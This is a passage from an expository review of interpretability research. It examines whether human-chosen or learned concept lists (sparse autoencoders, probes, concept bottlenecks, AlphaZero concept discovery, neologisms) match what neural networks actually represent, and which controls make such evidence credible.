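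Their model replaces the single list with a decision tree that uses a few concepts at each branching point. It might first separate animals from vehicles, then one animal from another. On the ten kinds of object, its accuracy is 91.6% with selected phrases and 76.5% with random ones. The accuracy with selected phrases is about the same as before, so the gap widened almost entirely because accuracy with random phrases fell. As with Yan and colleagues' 64 strings, the meaning of the phrases matters more when each decision can use only a few of them.

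The same caution applies to another use of such phrases. According to *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), Roth and colleagues found that random words worked as well as a language model's descriptions when the text also included the class name.

### Sensible names in an untrained network

Discovered concepts can also score well for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text.

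Heap and colleagues scored the SAE entries with a common automatic procedure. One language model sees passages in which an entry is active and writes an explanation, such as "words for size". A language model then gets passages with certain words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks are in the right places. In the largest Pythia model, these scores were much the same for trained and random weights, and the reconstruction scores were also similar. To check that the procedure could give low scores, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual vector, and the explanations then did little better than chance.

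The random networks' entries often had good names. One was active on the word "small" and another on "tasks". Heap and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on learning. If the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz$ with most components of $z$ equal to zero, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $WDz$, which is again a sum of a few directions with the same $z$. Text has this sparse structure because it consists of distinct words, and the structure can survive many random layers, where an SAE will find it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

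One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones, namely how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the entries there stood for something more abstract than a word. In the random models, it stayed low. Only the trained models had entries that were active on many different words and still had an accurate explanation.

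The scores are not always similar. They were less similar in the smallest models, an earlier study of one-layer language models had found a clear difference, and SAEs for chess-playing models did considerably better on trained networks. The result from Heap and colleagues shows that a good average score does not prove that the concepts come from the network's training. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

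### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Researchers who want to go beyond prediction sometimes test for causal abstraction. They propose a simple algorithm with named variables and an alignment map that translates between activations and the values of those variables. Then they run the network on two inputs, replace a variable's value in one run with its value from the other, and translate the result back into an activation. Finally, they check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The proportion of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

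This is a demanding test if the map is simple, but hardly a test if the map can be anything. Suppose the input is two coins with values 0 or 1, a layer holds the single number $n=2c_1+c_2$, and the output is 1 when the coins differ, so when $n$ is 1 or 2. A lookup table can translate the four values of $n$ into the four pairs of coins. If we exchange the value of either coin and translate back, the output is always right, so the layer seems to hold two separate coins that the network has yet to compare. Another table can translate $n$ into "same" or "different", together with the value of the first coin. Exchanging "same" for "different" also always gives the right output, so the network seems to have compared the coins already by this layer. Both accounts score 100%, but neither would be available if the map had to use linear directions, because two coins need two directions and the layer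 has one axis, while "different" lies in the middle of that axis with "same" at both ends.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that causal abstraction is vacuous when nothing constrains the map. With nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy exceeded 80% even in randomly initialised models. The usual constraint is to require a linear map, but this assumes that the network represents its variables linearly, which may be false. If an analyst replaces a linear map with a nonlinear one and the same concepts now fit, the accuracy alone can't show whether the network represents them nonlinearly or the map is just flexible enough to produce the fit.

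### Seven concepts out of eleven

Random directions can also serve as a deliberate baseline, as in Eldagla and colleagues' study of reward models. They fitted one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space to what the choices of 941 people had in common. To interpret it, they used vectors for eleven concepts, including confidence, fluency and formatting. Each vector is a difference of means between contrasting answers written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured the cosine between each concept vector and the fitted direction, then compared it with the cosines for 10,000 random directions.

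Seven of the eleven concepts exceeded the chance level. Part of this result came from a slight overlap between the fitted direction and the direction the pretrained reward model already used for scoring. After the researchers removed this overlap, five concepts still exceeded the chance level.

The alignments are small, between about 0.03 and 0.08. A random cosine in 4,096 dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.016$, so a value of 0.05 is unlikely to be luck, but the concept then accounts for only $0.05^2=0.25\%$ of the direction's squared length. Beating chance shows that some relation exists, but a list could pass this test on every concept and still leave out nearly everything. Several of the concepts are also close to duplicates, so they are not separate findings. The vectors for "safety" and "values", for example, have a cosine of 0.98. By a measure based on how evenly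 the vectors spread over different directions, the eleven amount to about 3.5 independent ones.

The concept names are less well supported than the statistical results. Eldagla and colleagues had a second language model write the contrasting answers for six of the concepts, using the same prompts. The average cosine between the old and new vectors was 0.67. It was 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, so the two "repetition" vectors pointed in slightly opposite directions, although both sets of answers looked correct. Sampling noise doesn't explain this, because vectors from separate halves of one model's answers had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99. With the new vectors, "diversity" no longer did better than the random directions. They recommend reporting which model wrote the text, or averaging over several models.

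### When a gain does count

A better fit is still evidence for a list if the other explanations for it would have predicted a worse fit. For example, in the sentences about Mary and John, the list of first, second and third names failed even though it takes $3\cdot216=648$ vectors, more than the 434 of the list that worked. The smaller list therefore can't have succeeded because of its number of vectors. Four controls extend this reasoning to other cases.

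A random or shuffled set of concepts used as a baseline should have as many concepts as the real set and the same kind of decoder. Wang and Paschke score their selected phrases by the relative gain in accuracy over random phrases, which is 24.7% on birds and 1.6% on the small pictures. When the concepts come from labelled examples, shuffled labels are often a harder baseline to beat than uniformly random vectors, because vectors fitted to real activations tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary most. TCAV similarly uses random sets of photographs for comparison. Eldagla and colleagues flipped the labels that recorded which answer people preferred, refitted their direction, and got chance accuracy, so their method does not find a predictive direction in just any data.

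Researchers can also test a bottleneck model by keeping only the concepts that are irrelevant to the task and measuring how much accuracy remains. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes this test and extends it to the whole list, adding concepts in order of how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, weakest first. At each stage, it compares the accuracy obtained from the predicted concept values with the accuracy obtained from the true labels. If the predicted values of irrelevant concepts predict the answer better than the true labels do, they must contain other information. The paper's example is a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young".

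**Testing on data with the correlations broken** is the control that lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.45 in the photographs. It requires some idea of which correlation to break, which is easy for brackets or captions but much harder for a concept nobody has thought of. Moving to data from another source can also break some unknown correlations. Eldagla and colleagues found that a direction fitted on one collection of preferences did worse on another collection than the pretrained model it was meant to improve on, although it had done better than that model when fitted and tested on the same collection.

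If the list of concepts is adequate, the residual it leaves shouldn't predict the output. In the photographs, subtracting the activation rebuilt jointly from the two listed concepts leaves only a number on the third axis. For outdoor photographs this number is 0.1 with sunlight and −0.9 without, and for indoor ones it is 0.9 and −0.1, so it is positive exactly when the photograph is sunlit. The residual has 12% of the variance but determines the output completely, whereas the two listed concepts predict it correctly only 90% of the time.

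The small cosines of the eleven concepts don't prove that those concepts are unimportant. On one collection, Eldagla and colleagues' fitted direction had a cosine of only 0.055 with the pretrained scoring direction, yet removing its small component along that direction reduced the share of choices it predicted from 70.5% to 66.3%. Removing the eleven concepts' directions and measuring the accuracy again would test whether they matter too.

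When a residual seems to predict nothing, the test may just be too weak. Eldagla and colleagues found no sign of individual preferences beyond the shared direction, so they tested their method by planting an artificial preference in the real data. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could therefore detect a preference of that strength, but it might still have missed one that was weaker or encoded differently.

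Adding "sunlit" to the list raises the explained variance from 0.88 to 1 and changes the vector for "outdoors" from $(1,\,0,\,0.8)$ to $(1,\,0,\,0)$. The change in the vector is stronger evidence that the original list was incomplete, because almost any extra direction improves the fit a little, but only a concept related to those on the list changes their vectors. If adding several plausible concepts changes neither the explained variance nor the existing vectors, the original list becomes more credible.

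When adding concepts to a list brings little improvement, this supports the claim that the list is complete only with respect to the additions someone tried. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, built a list of concepts such as "gasoline" and "knife" to stop robot-control models from carrying out dangerous instructions. A vision-language model collected the concepts from the robots' training scenes and instructions. Safety improved as the list grew, but hardly at all beyond 128 concepts. This plateau does not establish that the list was complete, because a list built from one benchmark and applied to another let through 27.6% of the dangerous instructions, compared with 10.9% for a list built from the second benchmark's own scenes and 73.4% with no list. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss hazards outside the list.

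## Concepts that people would not have listed

A list of concepts can fail to match the network's concepts in several ways, each needing a different fix. People may have left out a familiar concept, like "sunlit" in the photographs, which they can add with labelled examples once somebody thinks of it. They may have listed the right subject but divided it up differently from the network. They then have to relabel their examples, because a longer list of the same kind won't help. Or the network may use something for which people have no word. Nobody can write labels for that, so the examples have to come from the network.

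### Black and white, or mine and yours

The classic case of a wrong division comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move turns over any opposing discs it traps in a line between two of the player's own. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, OthelloGPT, on lists of moves such as "A4", with no board or rules provided. It learned to predict legal moves. To test whether the model represented the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from its activations. Linear probes did poorly and nonlinear ones did well, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

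*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model but changed the labels to "mine" for discs belonging to the player whose turn it was and "yours" for the other player's discs.

| Probe | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
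| nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy. A short calculation suggests that the 75% comes from recognising empty squares and guessing the colours of the discs. Let $m=1$ for "mine" and $m=-1$ for "yours", and let $t=1$ if black is to move and $t=-1$ if white is. A disc is black exactly when $m\cdot t=1$. As with the three coins, no linear formula in $m$ and $t$ predicts this product better than chance when all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares, and if it recognises all of them and guesses the colour of every disc, it scores about 73% over a full game, close to what the best linear colour probe achieved.

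Li and colleagues got a high score with a nonlinear probe, but such a probe can do the multiplication itself, so they couldn't tell from the score whether the model's representation was nonlinear or their labels were wrong.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses the new concepts. They added a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations to change the owner of a disc, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' more complicated edits through the nonlinear probe did about as well (0.12).

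In hindsight, people could have found the right division by thinking about the rules. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. The failed list of first, second and third names in GPT-2 Small was a similar mistake. Models other than OthelloGPT have also been found to track the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned the board layout and had very similar board features.

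OthelloGPT also represents a familiar concept that the original list left out: whether the latest move flipped a disc. A linear probe for "flipped" reached an F1 score of 97%, and subtracting its vector changed the predicted moves. Even the corrected list doesn't explain everything, because from about the middle of the game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first get the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler clues late in the game, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's own discs. But editing the model's representation of the board still changes its predictions in the endgame, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler clues.

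### Concepts as sets of inputs

The Othello example raises the question of when a human concept matches a network's concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. An SAE entry also has a set, the inputs on which it is active. The concept and the entry then match if their sets are the same.

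Let $C$ be the inputs that show the human concept and $D$ all the others. An entry of an ordinary SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. For a finite collection of inputs, a suitable single entry can exist exactly when

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\mathrm{Conv}(D)=\varnothing .$$

$\mathrm{Conv}$ stands for the convex hull, which in two dimensions is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Several entries together can also represent a concept, if one counts it as present only when all of them are active. This is possible exactly when

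$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap D=\varnothing ,$$

meaning that no input without the concept lies inside the hull of the inputs with it.

In the coordinates $(m,t)$, black discs are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and white discs are at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. A single entry can match "mine", but no single entry can match "black", because the line between the two black points crosses the line between the two white ones. Matching "black" takes two entries, one active when $m-t<1$ and the other when $m-t>-1$, since they are active together only on black discs.

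Other concepts fail with any number of entries. In the earlier example, where a coordinate was $2$ or $-2$ for the two kinds of edge and $0$ for no edge, the value 0 lies between the other two. Any combination of entries that is active for both kinds of edge is therefore also active where there is none. An analyst would have to replace "edge" with two concepts, one for each kind. (Counting the concept as present when either of two entries is active would also work, but Zhang and colleagues' definition requires all of them.)

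These conditions describe what is possible when the entries can be chosen freely, but training may not find such entries. Zhang and colleagues give another test for an SAE that is already trained. The test identifies all the entries that are active on every example of the concept, then collects every input that activates all of those entries. The concept has an exact match if there is at least one such entry and the collected inputs are exactly the original examples.

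Suppose the inputs are pictures of a tiger, a zebra and a house cat. One entry is active on the tiger and the zebra, and another is active on the tiger and the cat. "Tiger" has an exact match, because only the tiger activates both entries. "Zebra" has none, because the only entry active on the zebra is also active on the tiger, and "mammal" has none, because no entry is active on all three. For inexact matches, one can measure the share of inputs that either fit the concept or activate the matched entries, but not both.

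In this framework, an entry that is active on tigers and cars represents a single concept, the set of tigers and cars. People call the entry polysemantic because they have separate words for tigers and cars but no word for the two together. Whether an entry has one meaning or several therefore depends partly on human vocabulary. However, the framework can't distinguish concepts that apply to the same inputs, such as "zebra visible" and "zebra in the caption" when all the photographs have correct captions.

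### Chess moves without a name

The best evidence for useful concepts that have no name comes from AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations, even though the program had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack.

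AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network's judgement with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation that the search preferred and a worse one that it rejected. They then looked for a concept vector $v$ with a higher dot product along the preferred continuation:

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ at every step } t,$$

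where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves of each continuation. As with an SAE's penalty, minimising the sum of absolute values favours few nonzero entries. (As written, the condition also allows $v=0$, so a real computation has to demand some minimum gap.) Suppose that the preferred activation minus the rejected one is $(2,1)$ at the first step and $(2,-1)$ at the second, and the required gap is 1. The best vector is then $(0.5,\,0)$, which ignores the coordinate that points in different directions at the two steps. Nobody has to name anything, because the search supplies the labels.

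This procedure produces a vector for almost any pair of continuations, so the main task is to discard the bad ones. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that a weaker AI player without the concept improved after training on positions that illustrate it. It also had to be novel, meaning that its vector contained information found in AlphaZero's activations on its own games but not on games between human players. According to the earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in every 1,000.

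Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and solved further puzzles. The share of their moves that matched AlphaZero's rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%, with the average rising from 24% to 46.5%. This is encouraging, but the study is small and compares each player only with their own earlier score, so some of the gain could come from practice with this kind of puzzle or from realising that the obvious move is usually wrong.

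In one of the positions, most players would use a rook to continue the attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board, which is slow but is the only way to keep the advantage. Schut and colleagues say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying, and describe this one roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the board. They observe that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that break with human principles.

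The concepts were new to human play, but people may still be able to describe them in words. The novelty test compares two collections of games and doesn't measure whether a concept can be described. The grandmasters learned from examples without a definition, which is how one would add a concept to a human-chosen list when there is no word for it.

A drop in the accuracy of probes for human concepts is weaker evidence that a network uses concepts people would not have listed. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The researchers interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, which may be right, but the probes may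 instead have tested the wrong human concepts. The Othello probes for black and white also did badly, and probes for "mine" and "yours" did better.

### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that such cases are typical. They assume that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently, and that each has concepts the other lacks. They expect a careful comparison to find differences even in concepts that the two seem to share, such as "sentiment" or "high-quality code".

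The next premise is that understanding and controlling a machine are communication problems, so people need a way to refer to its concepts. A full record of the network's arithmetic would be too detailed for this, and a statement such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" would be too vague. Words that survive in a language tend to fall between these extremes, because people drop words that they can rarely use or that tell them nothing.

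Existing words also encourage confirmation bias. A researcher who names a neuron "sentiment" tends to assume that it responds to what people mean by sentiment, whereas an invented name is a reminder to check what the neuron responds to. Hewitt and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should create new words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that they want machines to learn.

To test this, the researchers added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model that represents each word by a vector. They trained only the new word's vector, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers to prompts that contained the word.

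For length, the new word replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". The original model never met the length limits on the test prompts, but with the new word it met them much more often.

Another word stood for diversity. The researchers asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Uniform random guesses would have a $1-(8/9)^{10}\approx69\%$ chance of finding a given number within 10 tries. Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so its chance of finding a given number was only about 20% on average, even with 100 tries. The new word made its guesses far more varied.

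Both experiments show that a trained vector can control a model better than an English word does. They don't show that English lacks words for these concepts, since the paper itself uses "length" and "diversity" to describe them. Only a third experiment tried to convey a concept from the model to humans. The researchers trained a new word on the answers that Gemma rated highest and lowest. When they asked for "extremely good" answers, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" answers. The good answers used effusive language, and the bad ones included refusals. This is a useful discovery about what Gemma rates highly, but ordinary words describe it quite well.

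Hewitt and colleagues discuss the objection that a longer description may replace a new word. They concede that such a description may exist for any concept, but reply that it would be cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". This is a good reason to invent words, but it is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title, because a cumbersome description can still explain the concept.

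A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), gives the objection some support. It asks models to describe new words they have learned. One-word answers were too limited, but answers to a longer questionnaire were more informative. For a word trained to produce wrong answers, the resulting description was that the model generates incorrect answers. But people had chosen this concept in advance, so it was bound to have a description.

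### How much ordinary words cover

The objection is trivially true if any description counts, because someone could describe any entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by listing every input that activates it. Such a list wouldn't help anyone predict whether a new input will activate the entry. The objection should instead be judged by whether a description short enough to use matches the network's concept.

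One way to test this is to read activations through directions that stand for words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, computed such a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change to the activation $a_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at the same token and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

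$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial a_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial a_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad v_w=J_\ell^\top u_w .$$

Here $u_w$ is the vector the model uses in its final step to score the word $w$. Moving an activation along $v_w$ therefore makes the model more likely, on average, to output $w$ now or later.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so a sum of enough word directions could probably rebuild any activation, as arbitrary directions can. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allowed only a few words at a time, typically no more than 25, each with a positive weight. With this limit, the words never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations.

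The researchers also built vectors for individual concepts by asking the model to "Tell me about" each one and subtracting the average over 100 others. Sixteen word directions accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of such a vector's variance, but this small part had most of the effect on what the model reported. In one test, they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it, and they swapped the chosen item for another in the model's activations. Swapping only the part made of word directions brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector, scaled to the same size.

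The 10% measures how much of an activation a few single-token directions cover, which is much less than what people could describe. The other 90% can therefore include concepts that have names. For example, when a passage called for a verb in the past tense, the model continued it correctly, but "past" did not appear among the leading words until the researchers asked about the tense. So the model used a concept that has a name without representing it in the form of that name.

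This approach can be extended from single words to phrases. A direction for "black" doesn't distinguish a black hole from black coffee, and adding the directions for "black" and "hole" gives the same result in either order. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, instead let the model complete promising first words into phrases, build a vector for each phrase from the model's activations, and compare it with the activation they want to read. They tested this on 2,400 prompts that require an unstated intermediate idea, such as "black hole" on the way to "event horizon". Across five models, the right phrase was among the top ten readings for 36.6% of prompts with Gurnee and colleagues' directions and 54.5% with a related kind of direction, compared with 21.7% for a method that uses a fixed list of phrases.

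*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a similar extension to models that also process images, representing a concept by a set of words instead of its name alone. Edits to the activations generally had stronger effects with larger sets, as one would expect if a longer description captures more of the concept.

These studies test whether a reading finds a phrase that the researchers already had in mind. They don't measure how much of the activation the phrase covers, and they can't detect a concept without a name, because every target had one. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of direction. When the method had to come up with the phrase itself, the range was 23% to 62%. The activations usually matched the right description once it was available,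 so most of the failures came from never proposing it.

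## What learned discovery finds and what it misses

*Position* argues that SAEs are best at proposing concepts, the step at which Gong and colleagues' method usually failed. According to the paper, SAEs do worse than simpler methods when people already know which concept they want, but are powerful when people don't. An "unknown" concept in this sense can be a familiar one. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it makes people click on a headline.

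### Known and unknown concepts

Most of the evidence on known concepts comes from two large comparisons published in 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on activations from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, and another on the SAE feature values for the same activations. The classifiers trained on SAE features did no better, even when there were few examples, the labels were noisy or one answer was much more common than the other.

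AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, uses 500 concepts and artificial texts with and without each concept. Four simpler methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present, detected the concepts better than the SAE did. AxBench also tests steering, which means getting a model to work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into a fluent and relevant answer. The researchers steered with the SAE by raising the value of the entry that best predicted the concept. Fine-tuning the model and requesting the concept in the prompt both worked better. After results like these, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

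*Position* explains the detection results by the fact that an SAE's values contain less information than the activation they encode. This can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier trained on few examples might still learn faster from a handful of active SAE entries than from the activation's thousands of coordinates. The SAEs did not do better even on the tasks with little data, where this could have helped them.

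The main example of finding unknown concepts is a method by Movva and colleagues (2025) that generates hypotheses from text. One of their datasets records how much engagement news headlines received. They trained an SAE on vectors representing the texts, kept the entries that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe those entries. Each description became a hypothesis about what attracts readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from other methods, such as asking a language model for ideas or counting phrases, and human raters found them more helpful.

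Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a method closely related to the SAE to study how a language model wrote a couplet that rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit". A learned feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported this. With a list of concepts written in advance, researchers would have found this only if they had thought to look for "rabbit" at that point.

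Errors also matter less in discovery than in detection. An entry that is active on only some of the texts about protests is a poor protest detector, but it can still suggest "protest" as a hypothesis. People can then label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. They need to test it on new data, because if an SAE has 10,000 entries and none of them is related to engagement, about 100 will still pass a test at the 1% level.

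*Position* acknowledges that the division between known and unknown isn't strict, and cites Arad and colleagues (2025), who found that SAEs are good for steering if one selects the right entries. The entry that best detects a concept may not be the one that best produces it. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026) support this for images in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 65,536 entries on CLIP and used an automatic tool to name each entry. They then set one entry at a time to a high value, had LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describe a blank picture in one word, and compared that word with the entry's name.

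About 39% of the entries fitted their names better than average, 44% steered the model better than average, and 19% did both. If the two properties were unrelated, 17% would do both, so a well-fitting name is a weak predictor of how well an entry steers the model.

None of these successes requires a complete dictionary. One good hypothesis about headlines is useful even if the SAE has missed many others, but an explanation of the network also depends on what the SAE has missed.

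### What each design can pick out

The flat boundaries of ordinary SAE entries limit the concepts they can match. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that every design has such limits, and that changing the design can reveal some concepts and hide others. Their article *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* describes the limits of the common designs.

ReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. So do JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each entry. In a top-k SAE, only the k largest entries are active, so it assumes that each concept occupies its own range of directions.

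Suppose that photographs of small, medium and large dogs have activations of length 1, 2 and 3 along the same axis. No flat boundary can put the medium dogs on one side and the small and large dogs on the other. If we ignore the constants in a top-k SAE's encoder, scaling an activation scales every entry by the same factor, so the SAE keeps the same entries for all three sizes.

A top-k SAE also uses the same number of entries for every input, although some concepts need more dimensions than others. In tests with artificial clusters of points, top-k SAEs rebuilt a cluster badly when it had more than $k$ dimensions.

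Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, in which each entry responds to activations near its prototype, a point in activation space. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and a suitable setting, the middle entry is active only between 1 and 3, so it picks out medium dogs. SpaDE also lets the number of active entries vary. It matched concepts better than the other designs in the artificial clusters, in a small language model trained on formal languages and in an image model. Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE around the two properties that their tests examined, so these results don't show that it is the best choice for every network. They doubt that one design can suit all data.

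Networks represent some concepts as curved shapes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week in a loop and colours on a bowl-shaped surface. Gradually moving an activation from the position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

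A loop lies in a plane, so a few entries that span the plane could describe every day. The five SAE designs that Bhalla and colleagues tested spread such shapes over many more entries, each covering a small stretch. In the case of years, some entries were active for one year in every ten, and others carried information about the decade. The SAEs could still rebuild the activations well, but only the group of entries represented the concept "year", so nobody would see it by reading them one at a time.

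Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped entries by whether they tended to be active together or tended not to be. This recovered known concepts, such as temperature and political bias, and revealed a scale of measurement uncertainty in scientific text, which they hadn't looked for. They call the method a workaround because entries that respond to several concepts make the groups less clear.

### Why retraining gives different entries

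Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different random values. One possible explanation is that some concepts are curved. If an SAE divides the loop of weekdays into stretches, with a feature for each, the stretches can begin anywhere, so two SAEs can rebuild the loop equally well with features that don't match.

A similar ambiguity arises in training when one concept contains another. Suppose a layer represents "animal" by $(1,0)$ and "dog" by $(0,1)$. Every dog is an animal, so a dog has the activation $(1,1)$ and any other animal has $(1,0)$. At least three dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly.

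| Directions of the two entries | Values for another animal | Values for a dog |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| $(1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$ | 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

If a top-k SAE can use two entries per input, training doesn't favor any of these over the others. If it can use only one, it must use the third, in which the "animal" entry is inactive on dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific entry has absorbed part of the general one. An analyst who read only the "animal" entry might conclude that the network doesn't represent dogs as animals.

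Therefore, if a second run produces different entries, this does not prove that the first was incomplete. The second SAE may have found a concept the first missed, or it may have described the same activations in another way.

### What a large enough dictionary should recover

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who also contributed to *Position*, propose in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) that some dictionary entries are not arbitrary. They assume that every activation is a sum of fixed directions, called atoms, with at most $K$ present at a time. Their first theorem is that if the inputs are varied enough and the atoms distinct enough, the atoms are the only dictionary of their size that rebuilds every activation exactly with $K$ entries. A smaller dictionary can do so only by using at least $2K$ entries for some inputs.

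Real SAEs may have fewer entries than there are atoms, and their reconstructions are imperfect. The second theorem covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ entries recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i\ \ge\ C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary.

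For example, suppose the $i$-th most common atom has a share proportional to $1/i^2$. The shares beyond the first $m$ then add up to about $1/m$, with the same constant of proportionality, so the theorem guarantees recovery of every atom with $i\le\sqrt{m/C}$. If $C$ were 1, an SAE with 10,000 entries would recover at least the 100 most common atoms, and one with a million entries would recover at least the 1,000 most common. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction in simulations, so the guarantee probably understates what SAEs recover. It still implies that larger SAEs add progressively rarer concepts while keeping the common ones.

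The theorem requires that the number of entries active at once suit the data and that training get reasonably close to the lowest possible error. Any two atoms must occur separately often enough, since no method can use activations alone to separate concepts that always appear together. A further theorem relaxes this last condition for pairs such as "animal" and "dog". It guarantees entries that are active on the right inputs, although their directions may differ, as in the first two rows of the table.

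To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 entries, on the vectors that two models produce from texts. They counted two directions as counterparts if their cosine was at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 entries had a counterpart in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas PCA directions from the same collections mostly had no counterparts, and the share that did never exceeded 15%. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, but it allows angles of up to about 46 degrees, so two counterparts may not mean quite the same thing.

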